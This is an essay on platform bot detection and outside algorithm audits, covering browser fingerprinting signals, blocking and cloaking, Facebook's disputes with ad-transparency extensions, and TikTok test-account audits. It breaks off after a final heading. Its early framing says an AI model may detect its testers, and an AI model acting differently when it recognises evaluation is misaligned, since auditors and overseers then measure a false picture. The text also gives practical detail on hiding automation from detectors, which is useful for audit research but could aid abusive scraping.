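# Platform bot detection and outside algorithm audits, and what their history predicts for audits of AI

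## How outsiders audit a platform and how a platform can recognise them

In an outside audit, people who do not run a computer system and cannot see its code test how it behaves. Researchers, journalists and regulators audit search engines, social networks, online shops and advertising systems, usually to learn what a system shows different people and whether it harms them. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024) uses a definition from Metaxa and colleagues, in which the auditor queries an algorithm repeatedly and systematically, records the output, and infers from it how the hidden part works.

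Repeating an action many times on a website usually requires a script. Platforms use bot detection, a set of signals and rules, to tell automated visitors from people, and a script that audits a platform looks much like one that spams it. A platform that detects an auditor can block the visit or return material that ordinary users never see, in which case the audit doesn't describe the service those users get. Audits of AI systems have since run into the same problem, because an AI company, or the model itself, may detect the tester.

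### The four common forms

A test account, or sock puppet, is an account that a researcher or script runs in imitation of a user to record what the platform shows it. Test accounts let auditors control how one account differs from another. Liu and colleagues gave each of their YouTube accounts a topic, had it watch 40 videos on that topic, and then had it try one method of removing the resulting recommendations. Pressing "Not interested" removed 88% of them from the homepage on average. Because accounts on the same topic differed only in the method they used, the researchers could attribute the difference to the button. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of Twitter before it became X, notes that test accounts also show the algorithm's baseline, since no real person's activity affects the result. Their weakness is that they may not behave like real users. *Tackling the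 Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025) argues that without a benchmark of real users, nobody can say whether an effect found with artificial profiles holds outside them.

Scraping is the automatic copying of pages made for human readers. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2021), a British research body, considers it good for describing a platform and finding correlations, but unsuited to establishing causes. In its example, researchers scraped workers' profiles and search positions from the freelance marketplaces TaskRabbit and Fiverr to see whether rank was correlated with race or gender. They could not scrape where the workers lived, so they could not rule out that distance explained part of any racial gap. Customers may reasonably prefer someone nearby, and in a segregated city distance is correlated with race. Scrapers also break whenever a site changes its layout.

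In data donation, volunteers let a tool, often a browser extension, copy what a platform shows them. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes a study in which 340 shoppers shared the prices they saw, which exposed shops that charged different people different amounts for the same product. Donated data shows what real users get, but the auditor has less control over what those users do. Ricks and McCrosky, whose 2022 study Liu and colleagues discuss, gave YouTube users an extension with a "Stop Recommending" button that secretly pressed one of YouTube's own buttons. "Don't recommend channel" worked best in that study, whereas "Not interested" worked best in Liu and colleagues' study, which used test accounts. The two results are hard to compare because the volunteers could press the button on any topic and then go on watching similar videos. Extensions also mostly capture desktop browsing, so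 the sample misses people who use a platform only on a phone.

Official data tools come from the platform itself. An ad library is a searchable public archive of the advertisements a platform carries, and a research API is a data interface that a platform builds and controls for approved researchers. These tools break less often than scrapers, but the platform chooses what data they include. *Auditing health-related recommendations in social media* (Lahsaini, Lechiakh and Maurer, 2024) studied personalised recommendations, so it did not use YouTube's public API, which returns only unpersonalised ones. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found that official tools left out up to about half of the posts that the platforms had shown to test accounts. Researchers therefore need another form of audit to check an official tool, and those other forms have to get past bot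 detection.

### What gives a script away

A platform can spot some automated browsers before it sends them a page. Every visit begins with the browser sending headers, short lines of text that name the browser and its version. Chromium, the open-source base of Google's Chrome, can run "headless", without a visible window, and its headers then contain the word "HeadlessChrome". *Detecting Bot Detection* (Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann, 2026) tested four browser set-ups on the homepages of 10,000 popular sites. Of these sites, 15.2% refused headless Chromium, while about 7% refused Chromium with a window, and about the same share refused Firefox with or without one. The study then retested headless Chromium, with only the headers changed, on 798 sites that had refused only that set-up. Of the 784 that responded, 75% let the browser in. Most of the gap therefore came from a label that an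 auditor can remove.

The visit also comes from a network address, and public records show who owns the address and roughly where it is. An address in a data centre suggests a server, since few people browse from one. Auditors therefore rent proxies, machines that relay their traffic through a home connection or another country. But Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, found that some of their proxies were not in the country the seller had stated, and suspected this was one reason TikTok banned some of their accounts.

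Once the page loads, its code runs in the visitor's browser and can check that browser for signs of automation. The plainest sign is the standard property navigator.webdriver, which is true when a program is controlling the browser. Gundelach and colleagues recorded which properties each site's code looked up. They also planted decoys, using names that automation tools leave behind and that no ordinary browser has. Of 7,944 sites, 34% read navigator.webdriver and 46% looked for at least one trace that is useful only for detecting automation.

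Research crawlers leave many such traces. In *Analysing and strengthening OpenWPM's reliability*, Krumnow, Jonker and Karsch (2022) catalogued those of OpenWPM, a crawler that at least 76 privacy studies had used by then. Its window opens at a standard size and position. When run without a display, it lacks some two thousand graphics properties that a normal Firefox has. Inside a software container, it offers a single font and lists VMware, a maker of virtual machines, as its graphics supplier. Its recording code is also detectable, because it replaces some of the browser's built-in functions and a page can read a function's source text. The researchers built a detector from these signs, and it identified OpenWPM every time. They also found code able to detect OpenWPM on about 14% of the front pages of 100,000 popular sites, including a few scripts that looked for it by name.

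Platforms with a login also have the account's history, including its age, its contacts and which other accounts have signed in from the same device. Many ask for a phone number and text a code to it. Phone numbers cost money and are hard to get in bulk, so the check limits how many accounts a spammer or a doctoral student can run.

Behaviour can also reveal a bot. In the audit by Lahsaini and colleagues, each bot watched only videos with "abortion" in the title, for ten seconds on average, and never the same one twice. That design suited the research question, but no person browses like that. How much weight sites put on behaviour is less clear. For *Beyond the Landing Page*, Sakib, Akram and colleagues (2026) ran crawlers over 2,000 sites and followed links past the homepage. When they controlled Chromium with Playwright, a common automation tool, refusals rose from 0.2% on the first page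 to 10.4% on the next five. Adding link clicks and simulated mouse movement barely changed that rise of ten percentage points, but replacing Playwright with a version patched to hide its traces cut it to 1.8 points. On ordinary websites, then, the choice of automation software seems to affect refusals more than simulated human behaviour does. We can infer little from these figures about a social network that has watched an account for weeks, because it has far more behaviour to judge.

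The browser labels each click as trusted if it came through the browser's normal input and untrusted if code in the page made it, and a site can ignore the untrusted ones. Facebook has used this check against a browser extension that collected its ads. The check is less useful against a program that controls the whole browser from outside, because the browser labels that program's clicks as trusted.

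AI agents that browse the web have made the oldest detection signals less useful. Many run on an ordinary Chromium browser, and *FP-Agent* (2026) concludes that network address and browser name alone cannot distinguish them from people. Sakib and colleagues tested two agents and found no rise in refusals after the first page. Sites that want to catch such agents have to rely on finer browser traces and on behaviour, which are also the signals most likely to catch a careful auditor.

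### Refusing, degrading and cloaking

Nearly half of the sites in the study by Gundelach and colleagues checked for automation, yet only about 7% refused a browser with a visible window. Many of the rest may not act on the result. Some may respond in ways that a count of error messages would miss, such as altering their pages, which the study did not try to measure.

Open blocking is visible to an auditor as an error page, a puzzle to solve or a banned account. The auditor loses data, and the loss is not random. Among sites that use the delivery network Cloudflare, 37% refused at least one of the four browsers, compared with 26% for its competitor Akamai and between 0 and 16% for providers that do not switch on bot detection by default. An auditor can at least count refusals and report them, but 83% of the 81 web-measurement papers that Gundelach and colleagues reviewed did not discuss blocking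 at all. Some refusals are also easy to mistake for a broken server, since Akamai mostly returned a generic error page.

Silent degradation lets the visitor in but gives them a poorer service. On social media people call this a shadow ban. The account still works, but nobody sees its posts or its likes aren't counted. A website can do something similar by leaving out parts of a page. *Beyond the Crawl* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Bilogrevic, 2025) compared visits by 30 people to 3,000 sites with a crawler's later visits to the same pages. It looked for fingerprinting, a tracking method that identifies a device by its technical details. The people encountered fingerprinting on 471 sites, and the crawler missed it on 211 of those, or 45%. Only 15 of the 211 had failed to load. On 135, the fingerprinting was on a homepage that the crawler had opened without trouble. The researchers checked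 11 of these by hand: five ran bot detection after the page had loaded, four were waiting for the visitor to accept cookies, and two remained unexplained. The sample is small, but it suggests that bot detection accounts for a good part of the gap, and the crawler's own log would not have shown it.

Cloaking means serving different content to different visitors. Wang, Savage and Voelker studied it in an early paper on search engines, where scam sites showed the search engine's crawler a harmless page and showed people the scam. *Cloak of Visibility* (2016), by Invernizzi, Thomas and other Google researchers, describes sites that use browser, network and contextual cues to tell real visitors from security crawlers. *The Chameleon Attack* (2020) lists four triggers from earlier work: repeat visits, the browser's name, a redirect by script, and the network address. Ordinary bot detection collects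 most of these signals too, so a site that can block a crawler can usually cloak as well.

Studies conflict on how often ordinary sites change what they serve to a crawler. Krumnow and colleagues cite one in which a Firefox browser under automation received 84% less third-party traffic than one without it, and another in which OpenWPM encountered three times as many tracking domains as people did. When they disguised OpenWPM, the number of cookies changed sharply but advertising traffic hardly changed. Sakib and colleagues launched one crawler in two ways and compared 875 pages. Scripts queried the graphics hardware on 1.3% of pages after a normal launch and on 44.8% after a launch through Playwright, probably because something about the browser suggested a bot. The two runs also differed in whether the crawler imitated human behaviour. An audit that used the Playwright launch would have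 overstated how much fingerprinting real visitors encounter.

To see why the response matters so much, suppose 20% of what a platform shows its users is harmful. An auditor runs 100 test accounts, and the platform recognises 60 of them.

| What the platform does with the 60 accounts | Accounts that return data | Harmful share the audit reports |
|---|---|---|
| Treats them like any user | 100 | 20% |
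| Refuses them | 40 | 20% |
| Shows them 2% harmful material | 100 | 9.2% |

The last figure is a weighted average (0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 2 = 9.2). Refusal leaves the estimate unchanged but widens its margin of error by a factor of about 1.6, which the auditor can offset by running more accounts. This assumes that the 40 surviving accounts resemble the 60 that were caught. If the platform mostly catches accounts that watch a lot of harmful videos, the estimate from the survivors will be too low. If the platform alters content instead, even ten thousand accounts would still give 9.2%, and the smaller margin of error would make the auditor more confident in a wrong figure.

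The auditor cannot work out the true harmful share from the audit result either. If h is the true share, d is the fraction of accounts the platform recognises and s is the harmful share it shows them, the result is (1 − d)h + ds. A result of 9.2% could mean that the platform recognises no accounts and the true share is 9.2%, or that it recognises 80% of them, shows those accounts 2%, and the true share is 38%. Comparing individual accounts may help, although ordinary personalisation can also split them into groups. If the true share is 20% and the platform recognises 60 of 100 accounts and shows them 2%, 40 accounts would be near 20% and 60 near 2%. Recognition can distort comparisons over time too. If the platform recognised no test accounts last year and recognises 60% this year, the harmful share will seem to have halved even though users see what they saw before.

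### Why platforms look for bots

Platforms have good reasons to look for automation, and few of them concern auditors. Bots post spam and try stolen passwords in bulk. They run influence operations, in which a government or a firm poses as a crowd of ordinary citizens. Mosnar and colleagues attribute the tougher treatment of their own accounts to the fight against these operations. Bots also load and click advertisements, defrauding advertisers who pay for those clicks.

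Privacy is another reason platforms give for restricting researchers. In 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a quiz app built by an academic. The app had collected the data through Facebook's official interface for developers. Platforms have since been able to argue, sometimes sincerely, that researchers should not collect any data about users. Scraping has raised privacy concerns too. Clearview AI, as the Ada Lovelace Institute recounts, trained a facial-recognition tool for police on photographs copied from social media. More recently, content delivery networks have begun to block AI companies' crawlers by default, and Gundelach and colleagues expect that academic crawlers, which use the same tools, will be blocked more often as a result.

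An audit can therefore give wrong results even when nobody meant to deceive the auditor. If a platform withholds ads from suspected bots to avoid billing advertisers for bot views, an ad audit will find too few ads. If it shows suspicious accounts only popular, well-vetted videos, it will look safer than it is. Often the site's owner never decided to screen for bots. Cloudflare turns on bot detection by default for its free customers, so a small publisher may block researchers for years without knowing it.

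## Facebook and the browser extensions that collected its ads and posts

A browser extension avoids most of these detection signals because it runs in the browser of a real person with a home internet connection and an account with years of history. Facebook can't block that person without losing a user. But from 2018 onward, Facebook repeatedly changed its page code in ways that stopped extensions from finding ads or reading whom the ads targeted. In 2021, it also acted against the researchers.

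### The Political Ad Collector and the word "Sponsored"

In 2017, Facebook users could see a political ad only if it appeared in their own feeds. That September, Julia Angwin and Jeff Larson, journalists at the American newsroom ProPublica, launched the Political Ad Collector, a browser extension that let volunteers share the political ads they saw, as Angwin recalls in The Markup's *Facebook vs. Independent Research* (2021). By January 2019, the extension had over 16,000 participants and had collected more than 100,000 political ads.

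The extension searched the feed for posts containing "Sponsored", the label Facebook puts on ads. It copied the ad's text and picture, opened the menu in the ad's corner, clicked on "Why am I seeing this", and copied Facebook's explanation of how the advertiser had chosen its audience. ProPublica's software then guessed which ads were political and added those to a public database. German reporters used the database to show that Facebook was running political ads whose origin could not be traced. In the US, the database turned up political ads that were scams and contained malware, and others that Facebook's own archive had missed.

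Until around May 2018, the label was a link whose text was "Sponsored". Facebook then mixed extra letters into the text and hid them from view, for instance by giving them a font size of zero. A person still saw "Sponsored", but a script reading the text found "SpSonSsoSredS". The collector's former maintainer described this change in Quartz. Later Facebook moved the label into the page's styling instructions, where a search of the text would not find it.

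Facebook also put an invisible "Sponsored" into posts from users' friends. Until then the collector had only missed ads, but now it could mistake ordinary posts for ads. This made a privacy breach more likely, because the collector might copy a friend's private post into a database of ads. Volunteers also noticed menus opening by themselves and pages jumping back to the top.

The maintainer kept the tool working by writing increasingly complicated code to tell ads from posts. Ad blockers, which have to find ads to hide them, also got around the changes. But the screen readers that blind users rely on to read pages aloud pronounced the padding too, so for nearly two years many of these users heard gibberish instead of the label. Facebook fixed this in 2020 after Quartz and others asked about it.

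By then Facebook had stopped padding the label on ads it classed as political. It still padded the label on ads it classed as commercial, including political ads it had misclassified. A collector that searched for the plain word would therefore have found the political ads Facebook already knew about and missed the misclassified ones, which an auditor most needs for checking Facebook's archive.

### The blocked click of January 2019

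Facebook had told ProPublica that it wanted the project to end. In August 2018 Rob Leathern, who managed Facebook's advertising products, said the tool "serves an important purpose" but that Facebook would start enforcing its terms of service and soon "transition" ProPublica away from the tool. In January 2019 the extension lost access to the targeting explanations.

Facebook had begun to check isTrusted, the browser's label for a genuine click, which a script in the page can't forge. Facebook's code ignored the extension's clicks on "Why am I seeing this" but still showed the explanation to volunteers who clicked by hand.

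ProPublica found the check only on that button. A script could still like a page, play a video or click an ad, which fraudsters and influence operations do in bulk. Facebook replied that it prevented "bot-like behavior" elsewhere by other means, and that the menu also contained options such as hiding or reporting an ad. It called the change a "routine update" against ad-blocking and ad-scraping plugins, and said these could expose people's information to "bad actors".

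The same code sent Facebook a log entry whenever it detected an ad-transparency tool. Facebook said it wanted to compare the number of requests for explanations from plugins with the number from people. But if such a log identifies the account, the platform also learns which users are helping an auditor and could show them different ads. ProPublica did not accuse Facebook of doing this. Deceiving volunteers would be riskier than deceiving a test account, since they are real customers and might compare their feeds with other people's.

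ProPublica could still collect the ads, but it lost the information about their audiences. Jeremy Merrill, who had helped build the tool, told Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, that nobody could fully understand the ads without that information. For example, a researcher could no longer see whether a campaign aimed one message at Black voters and another at white ones. Facebook's archive did not show this either, because it left out targeting by race, religion and party.

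Two other groups lost their tools in the same month. About one of them, the British organisation Who Targets Me, Privacy International's *Facebook political advertising rules block transparency NGOs* states that 20,000 users had chosen to share their ads with it. Its co-founder Sam Jeffers said in a report carried by The News Minute that repairs were proving much harder than before. Engadget (2019) also reported his claim that Facebook would defeat a new version of the plugin "within hours" of its release.

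Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had planned to promote an extension called Ad Analysis for Facebook before the European Parliament elections of May 2019. The extension was meant to show users who was trying to influence them, and using what information, and to compare their ads with those their neighbours saw. BetaNews' *Mozilla COO contacts European Commission voicing concerns* quotes the company's letter to the Commission, which said that Facebook's changes had made the first function impossible. The comparison also needed public data on European political ads, which Facebook had not yet released. In India, the news site FactorDaily was testing a plugin for that year's general election, built on ProPublica's code, when Facebook made the changes.

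More than 30 campaign groups, academics and press-freedom organisations protested, and Facebook promised to open its advertising API in late March, according to the Benton Institute's *Campaigners urge Facebook to restore ad monitoring access*. The collector was working again by June under a new owner, the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail*. Tom Cardoso, the journalist in charge of it, said in Nieman Lab's *ProPublica’s Facebook-monitoring political ad tool (which Facebook fought) is alive again* (2019) that the repair "wasn't particularly hard", though Facebook might well break the tool again.

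That seems to conflict with Jeffers's account. The two may have been repairing different functions, or Facebook may have stopped responding so quickly. Either way, for election audits, a few months' interruption can matter more than whether the tool eventually works again, because a repair that works in June is in time for a Canadian election in the autumn but too late for a European one in May.

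### NYU's Ad Observer and the privacy argument

Researchers at New York University (NYU) later took over the collector and expanded it. In 2020 they released their own extension, Ad Observer, which collected ads from Facebook and YouTube. Laura Edelson, a doctoral student in computer science, led the work with Damon McCoy, an associate professor. About 16,000 people installed the extension, which also gathered the targeting explanations that the January 2019 check had blocked. An extension can get past such a check by sending Facebook's server the same request that a genuine click would send.

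Clark writes in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy*, Facebook's public account of the dispute, that the company objected before the extension was launched. In October 2020, a few weeks before the US presidential election, Facebook sent the researchers a formal letter giving them 45 days to stop scraping. They kept scraping, and talks continued until the summer of 2021. On 3 August, Facebook disabled their personal accounts, apps and pages.

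The extension kept running, but the researchers lost access to Facebook's ad library and CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking public posts, because they could reach both only through their personal accounts. Edelson told The Markup that the extension's 16,000 volunteers saw only a very small fraction of the millions of political ads that ran each year. The project's public website, Ad Observatory, therefore took most of its data from the ad library and used the extension's data as a supplement. Without the library, the site shut down, along with a monitoring tool the team had built for civil-society groups. Other approved researchers who had been getting library data through the team lost it too.

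Edelson argued that this choice of target undermined Facebook's explanation. If the extension had endangered users, she said, Facebook would have sued, blocked it, or asked Google and Mozilla to remove it from their stores. The argument has some force but isn't conclusive. Suing a university or blocking 16,000 volunteers might have caused a bigger outcry, and companies often close accounts because it is easy.

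Clark wrote that the extension had been "programmed to evade our detection systems" and had collected usernames, links to profiles and targeting explanations, some of which were not public. He said it had also collected data about people who had never installed it. KPBS's *Facebook Boots NYU Disinformation Researchers Off Its Platform And Critics Cry Foul* reports that these people included advertisers, whose names, Facebook IDs and photographs the extension copied. Facebook also said the data could help identify users who had interacted with an ad. Edelson answered that only a public page can advertise on Facebook, so an advertiser's name is already public.

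The charge of evasion may well be accurate, but it does not show that this collector did any harm. After Facebook had disguised its label and blocked scripted clicks, any collector had to get round those measures to work. Quartz's writer had said openly that the earlier detector circumvented Facebook's changes.

Mozilla reviewed the Ad Observer extension twice before recommending it to Firefox users, and published its conclusions in *Why Facebook's claims about the Ad Observer are wrong*. It examined the code and the consent screens, and found that the extension collected ads, their targeting details and related technical data. The extension did not collect personal posts or information about friends, or build a profile of the user on its servers. Users could see what it had collected, and sharing their own demographic details was optional and off by default. The code was open, so Facebook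 could have pointed to any lines that contradicted Mozilla's description.

Mozilla was not neutral, since Facebook had disabled Mozilla's own tool in 2019. A review also covers only the version the reviewers read. According to its listing in Mozilla's add-on store, Ad Observer requests access to the user's data on all of facebook.com, far more than it needs for ads. The volunteers and Facebook had to trust the developers not to use the rest of the data.

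Facebook also cited an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency. The company had accepted the order, which covered how it handled privacy, in 2019, when it paid a $5 billion penalty to settle the Cambridge Analytica case. Clark wrote that the closures were "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order". Two days later Samuel Levine, who headed the agency's consumer-protection bureau, wrote in *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree* (2021) that it was inaccurate to suggest the order had required them. He said the order allowed Facebook to make exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, and he hoped the company was not using privacy as a pretext. By then Facebook had corrected itself and said the researchers had broken its own privacy terms, which it had written in response to the order (ITPro, *FTC scolds Facebook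 for citing it in researcher ban*).

The company had offered the researchers a different dataset, on ad targeting in the 2020 election, which Clark called more comprehensive than theirs. In a letter (US Senate, 2021), Senators Amy Klobuchar, Christopher Coons and Mark Warner cited press reports that this dataset covered only the three months before the vote and left out ads seen by fewer than 100 people. Auditors looking for narrowly targeted messages would most want to see the omitted ads, and they couldn't use a finished archive to monitor the next campaign.

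The evidence favours the researchers on the specific accusation, but Facebook's general worry is more reasonable. It had recently paid a very large fine over Cambridge Analytica, and it had no quick way to tell a careful extension from a careless one. Alex Stamos, its former security chief, had made a similar point in 2019, arguing that press coverage of that case had made researchers' work harder. Stratechery's *Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory, Facebook’s FTC Decrees, Tradeoffs and Politics* also argued that Facebook was right on the core issue but had handled it almost completely wrong.

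The Knight First Amendment Institute, a legal centre at Columbia University that represented Edelson and McCoy, had proposed in 2018 that Facebook add a "safe harbor" to its terms for journalists and researchers who followed certain privacy safeguards. The talks ended without an agreement.

### Junk text in the accessibility tags

A month after the account closures, Facebook changed its pages again and began filling their ARIA tags with superfluous text. These tags are pieces of code that a browser does not display but that screen readers use to work out a page's structure and read it aloud. NYU's extension used them to recognise ads because they described the page in fairly plain terms.

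The Markup's *Facebook Rolls Out News Feed Change That Blocks Watchdogs from Gathering Data* describes how the newsroom discovered the change. Its own audit, Citizen Browser, recorded what Facebook showed a group of users. In early September 2021 the audit began collecting less data, and staff looked for the cause. NYU's team also saw a sharp drop in its data, until it found a fix that restored the usual amount. Around the same time, users of some ad blockers noticed more ads getting through.

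Facebook had apparently tried to keep screen readers from reading the new text, but a developer at The Markup heard Microsoft's Narrator read out a string of junk characters in Chrome. Jared Smith of WebAIM, a web accessibility non-profit, reviewed the code and said he had never seen such tags misused on this scale.

Facebook's spokesperson wrote that the company "did not make any code changes to block these research projects". Gizmodo (2021) also believed that the changes were aimed at ad blockers, but that they hurt researchers and blind users as well.

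Data collected in the weeks before anyone noticed the problem could mislead the people using it. If a collector suddenly recognises half as many ads, Facebook will appear to be running half as many. The Markup caught the problem because it was monitoring the volume of incoming data, but a smaller project might have published the decline as a finding. An auditor can guard against this by having a few volunteers count the ads in their feeds by hand each week and comparing their counts with what the extension recorded.

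### AlgorithmWatch's study of Instagram

Facebook also owned Instagram. In March 2020 the German non-profit AlgorithmWatch released an extension that copied volunteers' Instagram feeds, to study how Instagram ranked ordinary posts. About 1,500 people installed it over the following 14 months. AlgorithmWatch concluded that Instagram probably encouraged people to post pictures that showed their bodies in particular ways, and that politicians probably reached more people when their posts contained no text. It acknowledged that this was not a precise audit of the algorithm. Facebook denied both findings and called the research "flawed in a number of ways", without listing the flaws.

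In early May 2021 Facebook asked AlgorithmWatch for a meeting. By AlgorithmWatch's account, Facebook said that the project broke its ban on automated data collection and that the company would have to move "to more formal engagement" unless AlgorithmWatch resolved the matter. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat to sue. The words it quotes from Facebook do not mention a lawsuit, but a small non-profit might reasonably have read them that way. On 13 July AlgorithmWatch ended the project and deleted its data, though its media partners kept anonymised versions. It said that an organisation of its size could not risk going to court against a company worth a trillion dollars. It went public only in August, after the closures at NYU.

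Facebook also argued that the extension broke the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, because it collected pictures posted by people who had never agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch replied that its server deleted such data on arrival, and that anyone could check this in the published code. That is a good answer to the charge of keeping other people's data, but a weaker one to the charge of collecting it, since the pictures had already left the volunteer's computer. Facebook's privacy argument was stronger against AlgorithmWatch than against NYU, because a study of how Instagram ranks friends' posts can hardly avoid handling those posts, while a study of ads can.

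AlgorithmWatch ended the study because of what a court case might have cost. The extension was still collecting data when AlgorithmWatch shut it down, so Facebook did not need to detect or block it.

### Ad blockers as an explanation for the code changes

Facebook was fighting ad blockers before any of these audits began. In 2016 it announced that it would show ads on its desktop site even to people who used ad blockers. At that time the code of each ad contained the letters "ei", a marker that ordinary posts lacked. According to Adblock Plus, one of the blockers, Facebook changed its markers, the volunteers who maintain the filter lists found new ones, and Facebook removed those too. ProPublica's extension appeared in 2017.

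The BBC also treated the padded label as a measure against ad blockers. *Facebook's hidden battle against ad-blockers* describes how developers of the blocker uBlock Origin found a reliable way to recognise ads by the name of a container in the page. Facebook renamed the container within two days.

Facebook also had a financial reason to target ad blockers. They cost it money every time they hide an ad, whereas collectors leave every ad visible. The padded label and the junk ARIA text hampered both kinds of tool because both have to find ads first. Facebook eventually left the label on declared political ads alone, although a company trying to keep political ads from auditors would have disguised those first. Ad blockers are therefore probably the main reason for both changes, and Facebook's denial in 2021 is largely believable. But by 2021 the company knew from experience that such changes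 broke research tools, and it still made another.

The January 2019 check blocked scripted clicks on the menu that explains why a user is seeing an ad. This would hardly hinder an ad blocker, which has no use for that explanation. Alex Abdo, a lawyer at the Knight Institute, asked at the time how many ad blockers had used the function that Facebook disabled. In its statement, Facebook named ad-scraping plugins as well as ad blockers, and in its log it counted tools that identified content without permission.

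Facebook also limited how often people could open the same menu. The British consumer group Which? found that people who opened the explanation many times in succession lost access to it, typically for about an hour. Facebook confirmed that this was deliberate and said it was meant to stop bots and malware from scraping its transparency tools. Targeting explanations can reveal something about the user, so limiting access to them could protect privacy. But the added protection was small, because an extension with access to facebook.com can already read everything else on the page, including the user's name and friends' posts. The simplest reading is that Facebook wanted to stop anyone from collecting targeting data in bulk, and ProPublica, Mozilla and Who Targets Me were all collecting it that way.

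If Facebook was targeting only ad blockers, it could have exempted researchers. An ad blocker could read any clean label that an approved extension could read, but Facebook could have avoided that problem by sending approved projects the same data directly, with each volunteer's permission. Its refusal to agree on any exemption is stronger evidence of its attitude to outside audits than the junk code is.

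### Extension-based research in 2025 and 2026

In August 2026 the developers of uBlock Origin gave up on blocking Facebook's ads. They said their team was too small to keep up with Facebook's changes (Brinkmann, 2026, *uBlock Origin gives up on playing whac-a-mole with Facebook ads*). AfterDawn's *uBlock Origin gives up* (2026) adds that Facebook can alter its ads at will because it serves them from its own servers, while most sites use outside companies to serve theirs. The developers invited volunteers to take over the work.

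This outcome is surprising because Arvind Narayanan of Princeton had argued early on that Facebook was bound to lose. MIT Technology Review's *Facebook Can't Win Against Ad Blockers, and Here's the Proof* described his reasoning: regulators require ads to carry a label that people can see, so a program that examines the visible page can always find it. Narayanan and a colleague built one that worked. The argument still seems right in principle, but it leaves out the work of maintaining such a program. uBlock Origin's small team of developers stopped because of that work, and research teams are usually small too.

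Auditors have an advantage over ad blockers, which must recognise an ad before the user sees it. An auditor can save the feed and search it for ads weeks later, after repairing the detector. However, saving the feed means storing friends' posts along with the ads. Facebook accused NYU of storing such posts, but Mozilla found that NYU did not. By disguising its ads, Facebook makes it harder to maintain a more private extension that saves only ads.

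NYU's extension now looks dormant, since its last update in Mozilla's store was in November 2022. Who Targets Me repaired its plugin after 2019 and has run it in more than 20 countries. The plugin again records both ads and their targeting.

Some of the most ambitious recent extensions change the feed instead of only recording it. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) is a practical guide to such experiments, which need no cooperation from the platform. The extension intercepts the data the platform's server sends to the browser, reorders or removes posts, and passes the result to the page. Because it acts before the page is built, it avoids tricks that exist only in the finished page, such as letters with a font size of zero, but a platform can also change the format of the data.

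*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) used this approach on X. An extension and a cloud server reordered participants' feeds in real time, so some saw more posts hostile to the other party and others saw fewer. This changed how participants felt about their political opponents. An extension that only recorded feeds could not have shown this effect, because people who see more hostile posts may have been more hostile to begin with.

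*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) extended the method to Facebook, X and Reddit. When a participant opened one of these sites, the extension requested the first 50 to 100 posts or comments from the platform and sent their text to the researchers' server. The server applied one of five experimental rankings, some of which could add posts as well as reorder them, and returned the new feed. Two sevenths of the participants were in a control group. The researchers recruited participants between July and September 2024, and 17,095 people installed the extension.

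Only 9,386 of them, or 55%, kept it for at least a week. Test accounts don't have this problem. If the people who left disliked a particular ranking, those who stayed will make that ranking look better than it is, so researchers have to compare how many people left each group. The method is also easy to spot. A request for 50 to 100 posts the moment a page loads is probably unusual, and a platform that wanted to stop such experiments could start by looking for those requests.

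Phones remain the largest gap, since a browser extension can't read what appears in Facebook's or Instagram's app. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* accepted only people who said they did at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop computer. Researchers can instead ask volunteers to record their screens, which captures the label as people see it, however it is coded. But a recording also captures private messages and everything else on the screen, and someone has to turn the video into a list of posts and ads. It includes an ad's targeting explanation only if the volunteer opens it.

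## Automated test accounts on TikTok and YouTube

Researchers who use test accounts don't have to recruit volunteers or handle strangers' private messages. But test accounts are easier to block than browser extensions, because a new account has no history and a script does its browsing. On TikTok and YouTube, researchers often have little choice, since each user gets a separate feed that an auditor can see only by watching as a user. YouTube's data interface once let researchers trace chains of recommendations, but according to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* it no longer does.

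### Rerunning the TikTok audits

In January and February 2025, Mosnar and colleagues at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies in Bratislava repeated earlier audits of TikTok's For You feed, the stream of recommended videos on its home screen. In the two main earlier audits, Boeker and Urman and Vombatkere and colleagues had asked which of a user's actions shape the feed most.

The team ran new accounts in pairs. Both accounts watched videos on TikTok's website at the same time. The control did nothing else, while the other account differed in one way: it appeared to be in another country, watched some videos for longer, liked some, or followed some creators. Each account went through four sessions of 250 videos, about a day apart, which gave TikTok time to react. If the two feeds differed by more than chance would explain, the one difference between the accounts should be the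 cause.

Chance explains much of the difference between feeds, however. Two accounts that behaved identically got feeds that were only 10% alike, measured by the hashtags on the videos. Boeker and Urman had found 35%. With that much noise, a single pair of accounts is weak evidence, and 13 of the 17 scenarios had only one pair.

The rerun took about nine person-months over five months. One earlier team's code repository no longer existed, and the other team had published incomplete code. Neither paper gave every detail needed to repeat the study, such as how long a bot watched each video. TikTok also changed its page code several times during the project, and the code differed between countries. About one in four videos was now an ad and one in twenty was a live stream, far more than before, so the bots needed new rules for both.

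Some of the main findings reversed. The earlier audits had found that following a creator affected the feed most, and that watching a video mattered about as much as liking it. In 2025 watching had the strongest effect and following came second, while likes counted only if the account kept liking the same subjects. The earlier audits had also found that watching more than 75% of a video added little. Mosnar and colleagues found that playing a video four times had a strong effect, although playing it twice had hardly more effect than playing it once.

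TikTok may have changed its algorithm in between, but the earlier work also had a flaw. In some set-ups, the bot watched a smaller share of each video it was supposed to favour than of other videos, which gave TikTok the opposite of the intended signal. The results also depend on the measure used. TikTok tends to show more obscure videos as it learns what someone likes, so a fall in average popularity can be a sign of personalisation. Popularity fell by 70% for accounts that watched chosen subjects for longer, but it also fell by 64% for their controls. When feeds were compared by hashtags, those accounts' feeds changed while the controls' stayed stable.

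### Twenty bans and a data request

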